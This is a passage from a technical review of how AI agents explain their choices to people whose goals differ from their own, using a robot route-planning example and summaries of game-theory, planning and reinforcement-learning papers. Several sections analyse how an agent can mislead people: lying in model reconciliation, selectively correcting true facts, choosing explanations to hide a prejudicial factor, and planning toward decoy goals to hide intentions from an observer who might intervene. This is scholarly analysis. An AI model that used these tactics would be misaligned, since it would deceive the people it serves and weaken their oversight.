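At *b* = 1/20, three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 / 20 = 0.6, which is below 1, while four would give 1.2, so the robot can use at most three. It can say that the crowding is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. It is most precise about quiet hallways, because understating the crowding would not get it what it wants. At *b* = 1/4, even two messages are too many, and the human learns nothing. At *b* = 0, the robot can report *s* exactly. At every level of bias, including zero, there is also an equilibrium in which the human ignores the robot and the robot has no reason to say anything meaningful.

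The bias hurts the robot as well. At *b* = 1/20 its average loss is 0.018, but if it could report nothing but the true reading, its loss would be 0.0025 and the human's would be zero. An owner who knows this has a selfish reason to fit a display that shows the raw sensor reading. Crawford and Sobel found, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns anything, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most messages, and that the receiver does better in it when the two goals are closer. *Noisy talk* shows that in the example above, a small chance of garbled messages can make the parties better off at almost every level of bias.

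The same reasoning applies to the two routes through the building. Suppose the expected number of collisions on South, *c*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and only the robot knows its value. The human has *k* = 5, so his penalty is 12.5 on North and 7 + 5*c* on South, and South is better for him if *c* is below 1.1. For the robot, with *k* = 20, South is better only if *c* is below 0.35. Without a message, the human expects *c* to be 1 and takes South.

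If the robot recommends North whenever *c* is above 0.35, a human who hears "North" can work out that *c* averages 1.175 on those trips. South would then take him 12.875 minutes on average, longer than North, so he follows the advice. The advice saves him an average of 0.31 minutes a trip, compared with 1.01 minutes if he knew *c* himself. It is bad for him when *c* is between 0.35 and 1.1, but he can't tell those trips from the ones on which North is better. If *c* could never exceed 1, the advice would be worthless, because he would expect South to be faster even after hearing "North".

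If a program truthfully reports only whether *c* is above 0.35, the human makes exactly the same choices as when the robot gives advice. So an explainer built just to report is safe only if its maker didn't choose the level of detail to steer people.

In this model, the human loses information but is not fooled on average, because he knows the robot's bias and corrects for it accurately. Someone who thinks the robot shares his goal would make no correction. Researchers have used mixed-motive games and deceptive explanations to study how well people make this correction in practice.

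### Claims the listener can check

Many facts about an agent can be checked, for example in a robot's logs or a planner's cost function. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) helped establish the argument that the receiver can infer bad news from silence. The sender with the best news reveals it. The receiver then infers that anyone who stays silent has something worse, so the sender with the next best news reveals it too, and so on until only the sender with the worst news has nothing to gain by speaking.

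Suppose the robot can open its collision log to the human but can't alter it. The human knows that *k* is 20, so he takes South unless the log shows that *c* is above 1.1. The robot opens the log exactly when *c* is above 1.1, and the human saves the full 1.01 minutes, as he would if the robot shared his goal.

This result holds only if the human reads silence sceptically, which requires knowing what the robot would want to hide. Suppose he knows only that the robot's *k* is either 20 or 2. A robot with *k* = 2 prefers South at every value of *c* up to 2. If he responds to a closed log by taking South, the robot with *k* = 2 will hide a dangerous corridor, and if he responds by taking North, the robot with *k* = 20 will hide a fairly safe one. Scepticism therefore can't protect a human who doesn't know the robot's goal. Telling him the goal helps only if he can also check it, for example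 by reading the setting himself.

The human also has to know that the robot has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. When the test shows poor quality, the seller stays silent, and the buyer can't tell whether the test was bad or inconclusive. Some information always stays hidden in this setting. Similarly, a robot may answer "no data" because its sensor is faulty or to hide an unfavourable reading.

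An adviser who wants to seem impartial may also stay silent. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) models an adviser who may or may not share the decision-maker's preferences but wants to look as if he does. Such an adviser may withhold a fact that he could prove. If advisers can commit in advance to a disclosure policy, and care enough about their reputation, the decision-maker gets the best possible outcome. Publishing a program with a fixed reporting rule would be one way to make that commitment.

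The sender may not know the receiver's goal. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) shows that this can prevent full disclosure, but only if the sender also dislikes risk. For example, a firm might rent out delivery robots and know how cautious they are, on a scale where −2 is fast, 0 is moderate and 2 is careful. Half its customers would pay 10 plus this number and half would pay 10 minus it, but the firm can't tell them apart. If it discloses a 2 or a −2, a customer will pay either 12 or 8. If it says nothing and customers think both extremes are equally likely, everyone pays 10. The average payment is 10 either way, so a firm that cares only about the average has no reason to stay silent. A risk-averse firm prefers silence if its robots are extreme, but can disclose without risk if they are moderate.

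A planner that minimises expected cost is indifferent to risk, so not knowing the human's *k* gives it no reason of this kind to hide anything. Its maker worries about complaints and so may have such a reason. In that case, the makers with the most unusual weights would be the ones that don't disclose them, and their users are the most likely to need the information. *Silence is Safest*, the two authors' summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites findings that top business schools are the least likely to publicise their rankings and that the highest-rated restaurants don't display their hygiene ratings. This is loose support, because customers presumably agree that a clean kitchen is better, so those restaurants probably had some other reason.

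### Picking one true explanation out of several

A sender that can't lie may still have several true explanations to choose from. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) describes a woman who earns €50,000 and is refused a bank loan. The bank tells her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan on €100,000. It may also be true that she would have got it on her actual salary if she had been a man. Asher and colleagues call such a decision overdetermined, because at least two separate minimal changes would each reverse it, and the bank can mention one while concealing the other.

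The robot's choice of North is overdetermined in this sense. It would have taken South if the expected number of collisions there had been below 0.35, or if its weight *k* had been below 12.5. A maker who would rather not discuss the weight can truthfully attribute the choice to the obstacles.

Asher and colleagues consider an explanation fair and adequate only if it resolves whatever puzzled the person and exposes any prejudicial factor that affected the decision. They study how long it would take to get such an explanation from an explainer who wants to hide it but must answer truthfully. They model this as an explanation game between one player who knows how the algorithm behaves and another who asks about it. The person asking can always get the explanation eventually, but how long this takes depends on which questions the rules allow.

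- If she can only say "give me another explanation", the explainer can go through every irrelevant one first. In the worst case the number of rounds grows exponentially. With 20 yes-or-no features and explanations that change up to three of them, there are 1,350 possibilities.
- If she can also ask about a particular change, such as "what if I had been a man?", she can direct the search. The problem is still as hard as any in a class of local-search problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast.
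- If she can challenge the explainer with a claim such as "my salary should be enough", and the explainer has to correct or complete it, the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the size of the explanation she needs. The bank would have to add the missing condition, such as her sex or race.

The last result depends on the rule that forces a cooperative answer, and Asher and colleagues acknowledge that this rule makes the game resemble one in which both sides want the same outcome. In practice, a court or regulator would have to enforce the rule. Still, the comparison is a practical reason to let people state what they expected and to require a direct reply. A person could challenge the robot by saying "South is 5 minutes faster, so it should win", and a complete answer would have to include the weight.

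An incomplete explanation can also do harm when nobody intends it. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) considers a car insurer that quotes a premium and explains it to a customer, who can then change something, such as the car, before applying again. The insurer doesn't know what the change would cost the customer. A change is harmful if, after its cost, the customer is worse off than if they had done nothing.

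Many explanation methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one. Vo and colleagues prove that an approximation can be safe for every customer only if it never overstates how much a beneficial change would lower the premium. They tested two methods on 100 simulated customers with a single feature. LIME, which fits a straight line to the model around one case, led 95 per cent of them to make themselves worse off, and a second-order Taylor approximation led 49 per cent to do so. Recommending a specific change and stating the exact premium that would follow harmed no one, even when the researchers generated the changes at random.

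That zero follows from the assumptions that the simulated customers knew their own costs, compared the recommended change with doing nothing and chose the better option. But "not harmful" only means no worse than doing nothing. An insurer can choose whichever harmless recommendation suits it best, without telling the customer about one that would be better for them. In a test on German credit data, Vo and colleagues tuned the recommendations and the lender's model together to serve the lender's aim, accurate prediction. The accuracy score rose to 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for fixed recommendation rules, and 84 per cent of the simulated applicants still followed the advice.

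### Lies in model reconciliation

Model reconciliation only allows corrections that agree with the agent's own model. An agent that wants the human to agree, not just understand, may have no truthful way to persuade him when their goals differ. The human with *k* = 5 still prefers South when he has all the facts, but a false figure could change his mind. If the robot tells him that South brings 1.2 expected collisions, when the true figure is 0.5, he calculates a cost of 13 for South and 12.5 for North. He then agrees with the robot's choice of North and wrongly believes that it serves his goal.

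*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of planning research, mentions lying as one way for an agent to reach common ground with a human when it can't carry out the plan the human expects, and cites an analysis of such lies by Chakraborti and Kambhampati. The more familiar options are for the agent to admit that it can't do something or to correct a misunderstanding about its abilities.

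Even if the robot is barred from making false statements, it can still mislead the human by correcting only some of his errors. Suppose the human with *k* = 5 wrongly believes that South takes 5 minutes and brings 1.2 expected collisions. South then costs 11 in his model, so he prefers it to North. If the robot corrects only the time, to 7 minutes, South's cost rises to 13 and he switches to North. The correction is true, but it leads him to the wrong choice, because South really costs him 9.5. Requiring explanations to be monotonic would rule out this partial correction if the agent applied the requirement to the human's own model, because learning the true collision figure would reverse his conclusion.

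### Behaviour that reveals or hides a goal

An agent's actions also reveal information about its goal, and the agent can take this into account when it plans. Besides explicable behaviour, Chakraborti and colleagues define two other kinds that help a cooperative observer. Behaviour is predictable if an observer who knows the goal can tell how the rest of the plan will go. It is legible if it helps the observer narrow down which goal the agent has.

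To make its behaviour legible, an agent chooses a plan that achieves its goal while leaving as few other goals as possible consistent with what the observer has seen. If the observer is adversarial, the agent can instead hide its goal by leaving as many open as possible. In a grid with three possible destinations, a legible agent turns towards its own at once, while an agent hiding its goal stays on cells that suit all three for as long as it can. A more deceptive agent heads for a decoy, so that the observer thinks a false goal more likely than the real one. Some planners add a security condition that the agent must behave identically whichever candidate goal is real. Otherwise, an observer who has the planning program could run it with each goal and see which run matches the agent's behaviour.

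If a robot in the building wanted to pass for one with *k* = 5, going North would reveal that its *k* is different. It would have to go South, which is 3 minutes worse by its own measure.

Whether an observer is cooperative or adversarial is a separate question from whether he shares the agent's goal. A robot with *k* = 20 may want a human with *k* = 5 to read its intentions so that he can stay out of its way. It has a reason to hide them only if he might use the knowledge to stop it. Explicable behaviour does not prove that goals match, because, as Chakraborti and colleagues note, an agent may achieve the goal the observer expects while pursuing another one. They also note that people asked to label what they expect of a robot may instead report what they would prefer, which makes some experiments on explicability hard to interpret.

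The surveyed research covers few cases of real conflict. The studies of obscured goals assumed that the observer had the same model of the task as the agent, apart from differences in what the observer could see and compute. All the observers were passive, whereas a person with a different goal might move to get a better view, ask a question or block the agent's path.

### Explanations chosen to satisfy the user

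A system can choose explanations for their effect without bad intent. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019), in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, recommend doing so when a system must balance the conflicting preferences of several people, a research area they call xMASE (explainable decisions in multi-agent environments). Since no single decision will please everyone, they argue that explanations should aim to increase satisfaction while taking fairness, envy and privacy into account.

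Kraus and colleagues give the example of a ridesharing service that asks Bob to share a taxi with Alice and drops her off first. The service could tell him that this adds only 5 minutes to his trip, that dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers, that she has to teach at 8 a.m., that she is paying $30 to his $25, or that sharing saves him $10. In their proposed two-stage procedure, the system first generates possible explanations. It then uses a trained model to predict how each would affect this user's satisfaction, and sends the one with the best predicted effect. To train the model, researchers would record how satisfied people are with a decision after hearing different explanations or none. Asking people which explanation they like would not be enough. Kraus and colleagues present the procedure as a research agenda and had not yet tested it.

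They acknowledge part of the danger. In places they assume that the system gives only true explanations, and they list truthfulness and the ethics of concealing information among the open problems. But privacy can be a reason to withhold information, because telling Bob about Alice's class reveals her affairs to him.

A satisfied user may be misinformed, even if every statement he receives is true. Suppose a shared ride would save Bob $10 but take 5 minutes longer than a taxi alone. He is late for a meeting, and the 5 minutes matter more to him than the $10, so he should take the taxi alone. A message about the saving would probably please him more than one about the delay, so a system that maximises satisfaction would send it, and he would accept a ride that is bad for him. His satisfaction might also rise for a good reason. If he believes that plenty of taxis are free at that hour and learns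 that there are very few, he is happier with the shared ride because he now understands his options. A satisfaction score can't distinguish between the two cases.

The objection is weaker when the listener has no decision to make. Kraus and colleagues describe two teachers who need the same classroom for 4 hours each. Alice can teach only between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m., and Bob only between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. If each teaches without a break, the only workable schedule has Alice start at 8 a.m. and Bob at noon. A system can therefore choose the kindest true way to explain this to Bob without steering him away from a better schedule.

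A listener may have a right to contest an agent's decision. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, warn that an explainer with a strategic advantage can obtain "misinformed consent" by giving a plausible account of a harmful decision. They imagine a bank that rejects a customer using illegally obtained data. If the bank's explanation fits everything the customer knows, the customer has no reason to go to court.

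Kraus and colleagues suggest optimising long-term satisfaction when the same user keeps returning. This would discourage tricks that the user later discovers, such as promising a quick ride that turns out to be slow. It would do little about losses the user never discovers. For example, Bob never finds out when he would have arrived if he had travelled alone, and the bank's customer never learns about the data.

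Krajna and colleagues would instead require an explanation to tell people the worst, best and likely consequences of a decision, and to take into account how the parties feel about risk. A message to Bob that met this standard would have to mention the 5 minutes. The standard depends on the explainer forecasting those consequences honestly, so someone else must be able to check the forecast.

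## Methods that work without knowing the human's goal

Trade-off explanations are one of several methods from planning and reinforcement learning that an agent can use without knowing the human's goal. In each, the agent reports the consequences of its choice and of an alternative, and the human decides how much each consequence matters. The methods differ mainly in how they pick the alternative and describe the consequences.

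### A separate total for each objective

Sukkerd and colleagues build their trade-off explanations on a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of acting under uncertainty. An MDP lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and the cost of each action in each state. For their indoor robot, a state includes its location and speed setting, and an action moves the robot to a neighbouring location or changes its speed.

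A standard MDP needs only one cost function. Sukkerd and colleagues also give each objective *i* its own function *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), which is the amount of that objective, such as minutes, that an action is expected to add. The expected total for objective *i* when the agent follows policy π from state *s* is

*J*ᵢ(*s*) = *q*ᵢ(*s*, π(*s*)) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)) *J*ᵢ(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. The total is the amount added by the next action plus the average amount still to come. To choose a policy, the planner minimises the weighted sum Σ *k*ᵢ*J*ᵢ. The weights *k*ᵢ affect which policy it chooses, but they don't affect the totals for a given policy.

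Intrusiveness has no natural unit, unlike time or collisions. A designer can assign penalty points for driving through private areas, but a listener wouldn't know what a total of 7 points meant. The explanation instead counts locations, for example 5 where the robot would not be intrusive and 2 where it would be somewhat intrusive. This also lets listeners decide how much each kind of location matters.

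### Finding an alternative to compare

For each objective in turn, the program looks for a policy that does noticeably better on that objective. Let *D*ᵢ be the chosen policy's total for objective *i*, and let δᵢ be the smallest improvement worth showing. The program solves

minimise Σ *k*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + *k*ᵢ′*J*ᵢ, subject to *J*ᵢ ≤ *D*ᵢ − δᵢ,

where the sum runs over all objectives *j* other than *i*, and *k*ᵢ′ is a small positive weight. In words, it considers only policies that save at least δᵢ on objective *i*, and picks the one that does best on the other objectives by the agent's weights. The small weight breaks ties in favour of policies that save more on objective *i*. The result is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

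The program solves for *x*(*s*, *a*), the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Each total is then a sum, *J*ᵢ = Σ *x*(*s*, *a*)*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*). Further constraints require the agent to leave each intermediate state as often as it enters it, leave the start once more than it enters it, and reach a goal once, so that the numbers describe a possible journey. Yes-or-no variables limit the agent to one action per state. Without them, the solver could return a policy that sometimes chooses at random, which is harder to describe.

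If δᵢ is very small, the alternative may be almost the same as the chosen policy and reveal little about the trade-off. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest setting a larger target and letting the alternative miss it at a penalty, as long as it still improves on the chosen policy. They don't determine the best target and penalty, but note that the target could come from the user's question, such as whether the robot could arrive within 9 minutes.

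The program then fills in a sentence template with the gains, the alternative, the losses and the reason for rejecting it. For the two routes, the message would be:

> I could arrive 5 minutes sooner by taking South, but this would add 0.4 expected collisions. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions.

If the chosen policy already achieves the best possible value on an objective, the message says so. In a user study, such explanations helped people judge whether a robot's plan suited their assigned preferences.

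The first two sentences of the example are true for any listener, but the third is true only if collisions are weighted as the robot weights them. To a human with *k* = 5, avoiding 0.4 collisions is worth 2 minutes, so saving 5 minutes is worth the extra collisions. The robot could avoid this problem by ending with "because I count a collision as 20 minutes".

The agent's weights also affect which alternative the listener hears about. Suppose a third route, West, is as fast as South and as safe as North but passes three private offices. The robot counts each office as 2 minutes, while the human counts it as 4.

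| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Private offices | Cost to robot (*k* = 20) | Cost to human (*k* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 0.1 | 0 | 14 | 12.5 |
| South | 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 17 | 9.5 |
| West | 7 | 0.1 | 3 | 15 | 19.5 |

The robot takes North. When its program looks for a faster alternative, it finds West, because by the robot's weights West gives up less than South on the other objectives. The human sees that West is worse than North and accepts North, without learning that South would have been 3 minutes better. The explanation is true and includes a real trade-off, but it compares North with the wrong route for this human. The human could avoid the mistake by asking about South, but only if they know it exists.

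### The break-even weight

With only North and South to compare, one number can summarise the trade-off for every possible weight. Suppose the chosen route takes Δ*t* more minutes than the alternative and brings Δ*c* fewer expected collisions. By the measure of a human with weight *k*, the chosen route is better by

*k*Δ*c* − Δ*t*.

It is therefore the better route exactly when *k* is greater than Δ*t*/Δ*c*. For North this is 5/0.4, the familiar break-even weight of 12.5.

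Once the robot reports this figure, a human with *k* = 5 who would otherwise have accepted North can choose South and save 3 cost units. For a human with *k* = 20, North is better by 3 units, so the explanation saves them 3 units if they would otherwise have insisted on South, and changes nothing if they would have accepted North anyway.

To use the break-even weight, people need to know only whether their *k* is above or below 12.5. They could also consider five trips together, over which North takes 25 minutes longer and avoids two collisions on average. The decision is hardest for someone whose *k* is close to 12.5, but a wrong choice also matters least for that person. With *k* = 11, choosing North by mistake is only 0.6 units worse than choosing the other route.

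A third objective turns the break-even point into a line. If South also passed one private office, and the human considered that as bad as *w* extra minutes, North would be better when 0.4*k* + *w* exceeds 5. The robot can no longer give a single threshold for *k*, but it can still report the three differences: 5 minutes, 0.4 collisions and one office.

The calculation also assumes that the human's goal is a weighted sum. Someone with a meeting in 10 minutes can't take North at any value of *k*, because North takes 12 minutes. They need to know that total, which they can't work out from the break-even weight or the 5-minute difference. Expected values also omit the probability of each outcome. An expected 0.5 collisions could mean an even chance of one collision or a one-in-ten chance of five, and a person who could tolerate one collision but not five would want to know which.

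### What an explanation is worth to the listener

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a person's decisions. They start with a decision problem, which specifies the possible actions and states of the world, a utility function that scores each action in each state, and the probabilities of the states and of the information a person might receive. For an ideal decision-maker, the value of a piece of information is

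average utility of the best choice with the information − average utility of the best choice without it.

In the building example, the utility should be the negative of the human's cost, not the robot's. Suppose a human knows everything except the number of collisions on South, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5.

| Human's *k* | Choice without the figure | Average cost without it | Average cost with it | Value of the figure |
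|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | South | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | North | 13 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | North | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The same true figure is worth 1 minute to one person and nothing to another. By this standard, a message has negative value if it persuades someone to take the route worse for them.

Real people don't always make the best use of information, so Guo and colleagues also define a behavioural value, the difference in average utility between people who receive an explanation and people who don't, measured in a randomised experiment. The 3 units saved by the person who would have accepted North are a gain of this kind. A third measure compares the best achievable result with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve knowing only people's unaided decisions. If those decisions already reflect all the useful information, an explanation can't add any.

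Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker who can already see everything the program used to produce it. Someone with the robot's map, travel times and collision statistics could calculate the 5 minutes and 0.4 collisions themselves. In practice, people benefit from a trade-off explanation because they lack the data or can't do the calculation.

The framework also covers cases where nobody knows the listener's utility function. It uses an ordering from the statistician David Blackwell, in which one message is at least as informative as another if it is at least as valuable for every utility function. This holds whenever a listener can work out the second message from the first. A listener can work out the robot's recommendation from the figures for all the routes and the robot's weights, but can't work out the figures from the recommendation. An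 ideal listener is therefore never worse off with the figures than with the recommendation, whatever their goal. This supports reporting consequences when the goal is unknown, though it ignores the effort of reading them.

Guo and colleagues also suggest a worst-case score, which is the lowest value an explanation has across a range of utility functions. For the uncertain southern corridor, a similar score over all values of *k* would be zero, because the figure can't change the choice of someone with *k* = 20. The figure would still be useful to many others, so a designer who doesn't know the listener's goal should look at the explanation's whole range of values rather than just the lowest.

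Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments to see how people use explanations. Both were shared-goal settings because everyone aimed for accuracy. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that most influenced the computer's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed average accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. A gain in decision quality is evidence that an explanation was useful, but the hotel results suggest that the gain may not come from the explanation's content.

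### Goals that can't all be met

Another way to explain a plan is to list the goals that conflict. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) develops this method for oversubscription planning, in which an agent can't achieve everything people would like. The agent must achieve its hard goals and stay within a limit on total cost, while its soft goals are optional. Planners usually assign a reward to each soft goal. Eifler and colleagues instead assume that the user's preferences are difficult to state or elicit, so the user looks at a proposed plan, asks questions and requests changes.

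In one example, a truck has three packages to deliver to different places and 13 units of fuel, which is enough to deliver any two of them but not all three. If the user asks why the plan leaves out the first package, the answer is that delivering it would mean giving up at least one of the others. With 16 units of fuel, the truck can deliver all three.

The three deliveries form a minimal unsolvable goal subset because the truck can't achieve all of them but can achieve any smaller selection. To find these sets, a program can start with all the soft goals and use a planner to check whether they can be achieved together. If they can't, it removes one goal at a time and tests the smaller sets. It can also start with no goals and add them. In the worst case, the number of planner calls grows exponentially with the number of soft goals. With 14 goals, there are 16,384 possible sets. A question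 about a particular goal reduces the work, because the program can treat that goal as compulsory and search only the others.

This method would help the human who heard about West but not South. Suppose the soft goals are to arrive within 10 minutes, to expect no more than 0.2 collisions and to pass no private offices. North misses only the first, South only the second and West only the third, so the three goals are a minimal unsolvable set. If the human asks why the robot won't arrive within 10 minutes, the robot answers that it would have to exceed the collision limit or pass private offices. The human learns that a fast route without offices exists and can ask for it. Unlike an answer found by searching for a single alternative, this one doesn't depend on the robot's weights, because it describes every plan that arrives in time.

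The method loses information by turning amounts into yes-or-no goals. The human learns that South exceeds the limit of 0.2 collisions, but not whether to expect 0.5 or 5. Someone also has to choose the limits. If the time limit were 12 minutes instead of 10, North would meet all three goals and there would be no conflict.

Eifler, Hoffmann and Frank explain why goals conflict by finding the smallest relaxation of a constraint that would remove the conflict, such as moving a deadline by an hour. In the building, the explanation could be that 2 more minutes would make all three goals achievable. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) extends the approach to requirements about how a plan unfolds. These are written in temporal logic, and the program translates them into ordinary goals.

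*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which adds a language-model interface, also defines the minimal sets of goals that a user could give up to make the rest achievable. Each of these correction sets must include at least one goal from every conflict. If goal *a* conflicts with *b*, and *b* conflicts with *c*, the user can drop either *b* alone or both *a* and *c*. The planner can find these sets without information about which goals the user would rather lose. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) similarly recommends that a planner without this information return each plan unless another achieves the same soft goals and more. In the building example, it would return all three routes.

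*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested goal-conflict explanations with people recruited through Prolific. Participants chose which goals to enforce, received a plan and revised their choices for up to 30 minutes. Half could also ask why a plan didn't achieve a goal or why no plan existed. The researchers assigned points to each goal and paid a basic £5, plus a bonus of up to £2.50 for a high score. Each of the three tasks had 100 participants, and many people took part in more than one.

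| Task | Goals | Conflicts | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon (family errands) | 13 | 25 | Higher with explanations throughout |
| Transport (package deliveries) | 15 | 37 | Clearly higher with explanations from 15 minutes |
| Rovers (data collection on Mars) | 14 | 102 | No statistically significant advantage overall |

Average scores were higher with explanations in all three tasks, and participants typically rated the explanations 6 out of 7 for helpfulness. However, the researchers removed anyone in the explanation group who asked no questions. The other group had no equivalent filter, so the explanation group may have scored higher partly because its remaining members were more diligent.

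This study shows that people can use conflict explanations to pursue goals the explainer doesn't know. But the planner had no preferences of its own and enforced whatever goals participants chose, so the study didn't test what happens when the agent has a different goal and can refuse to change the plan.

### Following the route the human had in mind

A reinforcement-learning agent learns its policy by trial and error from rewards. Many such agents store a *Q*-value for each state and action, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action and then following the policy. A person can't tell from this single number what the agent expects to happen.

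van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, explain an agent by simulating what would happen under its own policy and under the one the user asks about. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program turns this foil into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's values:

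*Q*_foil(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *Q*_question(*s*, *a*).

The second term favours the actions in the user's question. The reward used to learn it has a weight of exp(−(*d*/σ)²), where *d* is the distance from the state where the user asked the question and σ controls how quickly the weight fades. The foil policy therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to the agent's own policy.

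The program simulates the agent's policy and the foil with a model of the environment. It translates the results into concepts the designer has defined, such as being in the forest or next to the monster, and reports the differences. It can list only the outcomes unique to the agent's policy, or those unique to each policy. A person with a different goal needs both lists. "I will pass through the forest" describes a drawback of the agent's route, but the person also needs to know that the other route leads past the monster.

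Returning to the agent's own policy can distort the comparison for this person. Suppose someone asks the robot to take South because they want to arrive quickly. If the simulation follows their suggestion for a few steps and then switches to the robot's cautious driving, South will look slower than it would under a policy that served their goal throughout. The method also lets designers label outcomes as positive or negative, and a listener may disagree with those labels.

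The evidence for van der Waa and colleagues' method comes from a survey where 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. They tended to prefer explanations with more information and explanations about the whole policy rather than a single action. The researchers didn't test whether these explanations helped people predict the agent or make better decisions.

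### What the agent learned to expect

A simulation shows what is likely to happen when the agent acts, which may differ from what it learned to expect during training. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, propose recording those expectations in what they call a belief map. For each state and action, the map *H*(*s*, *a*) gives the expected number of future visits to every state and action, with later visits counting for less if the agent discounts the future. The agent updates it alongside its *Q*-values:

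*H*(*s*, *a*) ← *H*(*s*, *a*) + α[1(*s*, *a*) + γ*H*(*s*′, *a*′) − *H*(*s*, *a*)].

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action with the highest *Q*-value there. The term 1(*s*, *a*) adds one visit to the current state and action. Yau and colleagues prove that if both tables start at zero, the agent's *Q*-value always equals the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward.

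They also prove that nobody can in general recover these expectations from the *Q*-values after training. Their proof uses an agent at a fork where either branch can lead to a reward of 2. Both choices and the starting state have a value of 2 whichever branch the agent expects to take, so these values don't reveal which one it expects. The same problem can arise in any task with more than one optimal policy. It is still possible to simulate the trained agent, but a simulation shows its future behaviour rather than the experience behind its values.

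The difference between what an agent believes and what is true matters when training has gone wrong. In a simplified game of blackjack, one agent learned from a small, fixed set of past games. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the risk of going bust if it took another card, which explained why it stopped too early. Someone deciding whether to follow its advice would also need to know the true risk, because the agent's belief explains why it gave the advice without showing whether the advice is good.

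A belief map could also help a person whose goal differs from the agent's, because it records events separately from rewards. If a map for the building contained the minutes and collisions for North, the robot and the human could each weigh them by their own goals. However, the entry for South describes what happens if the robot follows its own policy after the first step, which may not be the best southern trip for the human.

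Yau and colleagues tested belief maps on blackjack, a pole-balancing task and a taxi simulation, but not with human users. Their guarantee applies only to agents that store values in tables, and the map is an approximation for agents that use neural networks. They note that the method works best in tasks with few states, where people can look at the map directly.

### Missing objectives and too many alternatives

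All these methods depend on someone having modelled the consequences that matter to the listener. Suppose there is a lecture beside the southern corridor, and the human considers disturbing it as bad as a 4-minute delay. North is then better when 0.4*k* + 4 is greater than 5, so the true break-even weight is 2.5. A robot with no model of noise still reports 12.5. A human with *k* = 5 who doesn't know about the lecture will switch to South and end up 1 minute worse off, by their own measure, than if they had accepted North without an explanation.

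Showing the routes on a map, as Sukkerd and colleagues do, gives the human a chance to notice the lecture hall. But adding every conceivable objective isn't practical. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues suggest limiting explanations to properties the user is interested in, but acknowledge that this raises the question of how to choose them. An agent that doesn't know the user's goal has to partly guess which properties to include.

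More objectives also mean more alternatives. Sukkerd and colleagues keep explanations short by showing at most one alternative per objective, so their program can miss South. A full list could be far too long, since with 10 yes-or-no goals, up to 252 combinations may be achievable without any of them being a subset of another. If the human names an alternative, the agent needs to make only one comparison, but the human has to know what to ask about.

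Contrastive explanations may also take more effort to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to predict how an agent would move through a maze. A complete explanation was a decision tree that gave the agent's action in every situation. A contrastive explanation gave the action only where it differed from the action of "Alice", another player whose simple rule participants had memorised. Elsewhere, it marked the agent's action as the same as hers. Each participant used small and large versions of both kinds.

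Participants answered faster with complete explanations when the complete and contrastive trees were both large, or when the complete tree was smaller. When both were small, speed didn't differ significantly, but participants found the complete trees easier. When the contrastive tree was smaller, it still had no significant advantage in speed or perceived difficulty. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing practice questions, so the results apply to people who were fairly comfortable with the task.

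This is a reason for caution about contrastive explanations in general, but it doesn't directly test trade-off explanations, because participants predicted actions and didn't have to decide whether those actions suited their own goals. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have added to the effort. Someone told only that South is 5 minutes faster and brings 0.4 more collisions faces a similar demand, because they need to know North's figures to work out South's. The robot can avoid this by giving the full figures for both routes next to the differences, which would also help the person with a meeting in 10 minutes.

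## Methods that infer the human's goal or ask for it

An agent that doesn't know the human's goal has to report figures the human may not need. If the robot in the building knew that a human had *k* = 5, it could compare North with South and leave out West, which suits this person least. It could also tell them how North scores by their own measure. The agent can infer the goal from the human's questions or actions, or ask for it.

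### What a known goal buys

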